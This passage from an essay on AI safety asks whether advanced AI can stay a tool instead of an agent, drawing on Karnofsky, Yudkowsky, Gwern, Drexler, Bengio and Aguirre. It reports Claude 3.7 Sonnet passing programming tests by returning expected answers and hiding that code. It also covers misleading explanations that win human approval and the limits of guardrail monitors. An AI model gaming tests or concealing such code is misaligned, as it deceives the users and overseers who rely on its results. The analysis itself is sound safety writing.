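Until recently, people could reasonably contrast strong narrow tools with weak general systems. AlphaFold was better than any scientist at its one task, predicting protein structures, while chatbots could discuss any subject but lacked expertise. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues still wrote that general systems were, for the most part, significantly below human experts on many tasks. Their best example of progress was OpenAI's o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and outscored people with doctorates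 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

By late 2026 that contrast was out of date. Genewein and colleagues list what developers have done with general models, often at great expense:

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics of fluids | a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time |
| Theory of quantum computing | a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups |
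| Software engineering | the translation of Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks |
| Computer security | the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs |
| Medicine | the generation and comparison of hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs |

A general model proved a theorem about what solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can do, which is the kind of work that mathematicians build careers on. Weather models, which are narrow tools, apply close relatives of these equations step by step but can't establish anything about the equations themselves. General models have also designed working protein binders and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.

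Systems that nobody built for those fields have thus matched experts in several of them. This is still well short of ASI, which would have to exceed large groups of experts at virtually everything. General models have not made narrow tools obsolete either, since Claude ran existing folding programs to design its binders. Specialist programs are also usually much cheaper to run, though that difference may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten.

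Very broad systems with expert abilities now exist, so the second of Shah and colleagues' claims no longer depends on extending a trend. The "nothing new" argument has also become harder to defend, because a system with expert abilities in mathematics, programming and biology is much closer than a calculator to what Bostrom had in mind.

### Keeping advanced AI a tool

If narrow tools have been useful and fairly safe, perhaps developers should make general AI work the same way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a small organisation that studied how to give a very powerful AI goals that were safe for people. Karnofsky complained that it had neglected the possibility of an AI with no goals.

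#### Karnofsky's Google Maps

Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and shows the user the best one. If she dislikes it, she can change the settings and get another. Google Maps has no reason to trick her into taking a route, because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

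Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step. Each calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then presents the calculation to a person, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A. The same chess engine would be a tool when it displays its analysis and an agent when someone connects it to an online board. (The formal tests of agency draw the line elsewhere, since they look at how a system chooses its outputs and not at who acts on them.)

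He thought that general AI could work as a tool, and that people should expect it to, because nearly all existing software did. He argued that a tool would not have to act to gather data, because it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. He also rejected the claim that an AI that improves itself must become an agent, since the improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. Others objected that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theories, so they would have to be stopped by security measures.

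#### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English but isn't. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and its user asks why, the actual answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a far more capable machine recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people can't even confirm for themselves that the protein folds as predicted. They would have to trust the advice, which would remove the human check that made the tool safe.

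The designers might then program the machine to give plans that people understand and approve of. But a search for explanations that win approval can find misleading ones as well as honest ones. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky wrote that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier than for an agent, although he didn't deny that the two might differ somewhat in safety.

He also thought that a planner would need to do original research to be worth having. Any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but nobody finds such solutions by ordinary planning. Mathematicians and programmers needed about thirty years to establish that number and write a program that finds the solutions. A machine that did better than humanity at such problems would have to invent new methods and write its own software, which is very different from ranking routes on a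 map.

Narrow tools weaken one part of this reply. Yudkowsky chose protein folding as an example of something people couldn't check, and AlphaFold can now check much of it, though not reliably for a sequence unlike anything in nature. A proof checker can likewise confirm a proof too long for any mathematician to read. So when people can't understand a general system's answer themselves, they can sometimes test it with an independent program instead of taking it on trust. This works only where such a program exists, and no program can check whether a plan for reforming a country's economy is wise.

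Karnofsky's forecast that general AI would remain a tool by default has held up badly. Language models began by answering questions, but developers soon had them running software, browsing the web and working for hours without supervision. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described the same progression in ordinary office work. The administrator would write a program that answered a question, then let it act with as little human input as possible once its answers were reliable. Learning to do this without damaging everything took long experience and many errors.

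#### Gwern's two pressures towards agency

Gwern gives an economic reason for that progression. Suppose a program speeds up a share p of some work by a factor s. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If people account for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The better the program becomes, the more its owners gain by removing the people. Customers also usually want a result more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the destination, and would happily let a car drive them there.

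People may also become worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. According to Gwern, after about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games in chess tournaments for teams of people and engines. Some of these mistakes were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find an alloy's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If it can only study tests that others made at random temperatures, it needs about a thousand. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, so ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random and log(1/ε) when the program chooses them, where ε is the error allowed.

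This shows that choosing helps, but the program that halves the range is as harmless as a calculator. Gwern counts many such choices as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on. AlphaFold constantly makes that kind of choice, and it is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Even if the best systems will make many internal choices, it doesn't follow that they must act on the outside world or pursue lasting goals there. A language model also gains much of its ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, before anyone trains it to act.

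Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof holds for the best possible agent with enough data, but it is weak evidence about what developers can build on a given budget. AlphaFold, which learned from a fixed archive, shows that tools can be very good. The economic argument is stronger, and the behaviour of AI companies since 2025 supports it.

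A related argument applies to tools that make plans. *Tools want to become agents* considers asking such a tool for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources. The AI itself is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could still refuse, but the advice might be sound for that goal and therefore hard to resist. AlphaFold can't give such advice, so the argument only applies to tools that are already quite general.

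#### Whether trained systems stay tools

Some writers think that developers couldn't keep advanced AI a tool even if they wanted to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers grow AI systems by training and don't design their behaviour in detail, so the systems do things nobody asked for. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Users reported that it also hid such code in other files. Anthropic hadn't wanted this, but training had rewarded whatever passed the tests.

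AlphaFold shows that the explanation is incomplete. DeepMind grew it in the same sense, since nobody chose its parameters, yet it has only ever returned protein structures. Training alone doesn't make a system take initiative. What a system is trained to do matters a great deal, and Claude was trained to complete long tasks by whatever steps worked. The page makes this point too, arguing that harder tasks require more initiative and that companies want agents because their customers do.

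#### Drexler's services

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly wrote about a single machine with a single set of goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected that this picture was modelled on an idealised human decision-maker. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, though no single service would have general abilities or goals beyond its current job.

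The idea suits narrow tools well because AlphaFold is already such a service. Genewein and colleagues' definition allows one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a collection of services that could take on any new task better than large groups of experts would seem to qualify as an ASI, even though each service alone would fail to qualify for the same reason as AlphaFold.

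People can assemble services into agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build safe systems from tools could probably build unsafe agents by the same methods. It quotes Drexler as saying that his model takes concerns about agents as given. Shah and colleagues also argue that if a dangerous ability came from combining several components, each easy to reproduce, a safeguard on one of them would achieve little, because someone could rebuild that component without the safeguard.

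The leading AI systems also depart partly from Drexler's model. Each is a single network that can translate, write code and discuss medicine, while his model suggests separate services for these tasks. But these networks use narrow programs for much of their work, as Claude did in its search for enzymes, so a network and its programs together look more like his collection of services than the network alone does.

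#### Scientist AI and *Keep the Future Human*

Two proposals from 2025 try to keep the benefits of a tool despite the pressure towards agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. The other would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than confident assertions. The system could help with research and also act as a guardrail for AI agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

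The guardrail is an appealing use of a tool because it allows for other people building agents. But it has to predict accurately what an agent's plan will do, possibly in an instant. If the Scientist AI is less capable than the agent, it may miss the harm. Its predictions could also affect the world once people act on them. A respected forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, and in another comment on Karnofsky's post, a reader warned that a machine built to be right might favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio's group wants to prevent this by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That might work, but the group would have to make sure that the training had produced such a system.

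Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three, such as AlphaFold, which lacks generality and autonomy. To prevent the full combination, he proposed legal measures that include strict liability for developers and limits on the computation used to train and run a system.

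A limit on computation would address Gwern's economic argument if governments could enforce it across borders, because it would then apply to every competitor at once. But it would weaken with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a fixed limit would allow performance that today requires about 243 times the limit (3⁵). Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would affect ordinary research.

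### Harm from tools without goals

Even a perfect tool can do harm if its user means harm. A program that answers questions accurately will do so for malicious users too. Bostrom made this point about an imagined machine that only answers questions, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Even if the machine worked exactly as intended, it could give its owner enormous power, which they might have no right to and might use badly.

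Shah and colleagues call this misuse, and distinguish it from three other sources of harm. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair. Structural risks arise from the way many people and systems interact, and no single one is at fault. Only misalignment requires anything like aims or knowledge in the system, so a narrow tool can be involved in the other three.

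In August 2012, a faulty software update caused a program at the trading firm Knight Capital to send out a flood of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Few people would call the program intelligent, but it could do this much damage because it was fast and had direct access to the market.

Google Maps can cause structural harm while giving every user correct advice. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

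Suppose the app then shows drivers a side street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, so each driver does best to use both. All 4,000 do so, and the journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back alone, because that would take 85. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it. The city could restore the 65-minute journey by closing the side street, without first deciding whether the app was intelligent.
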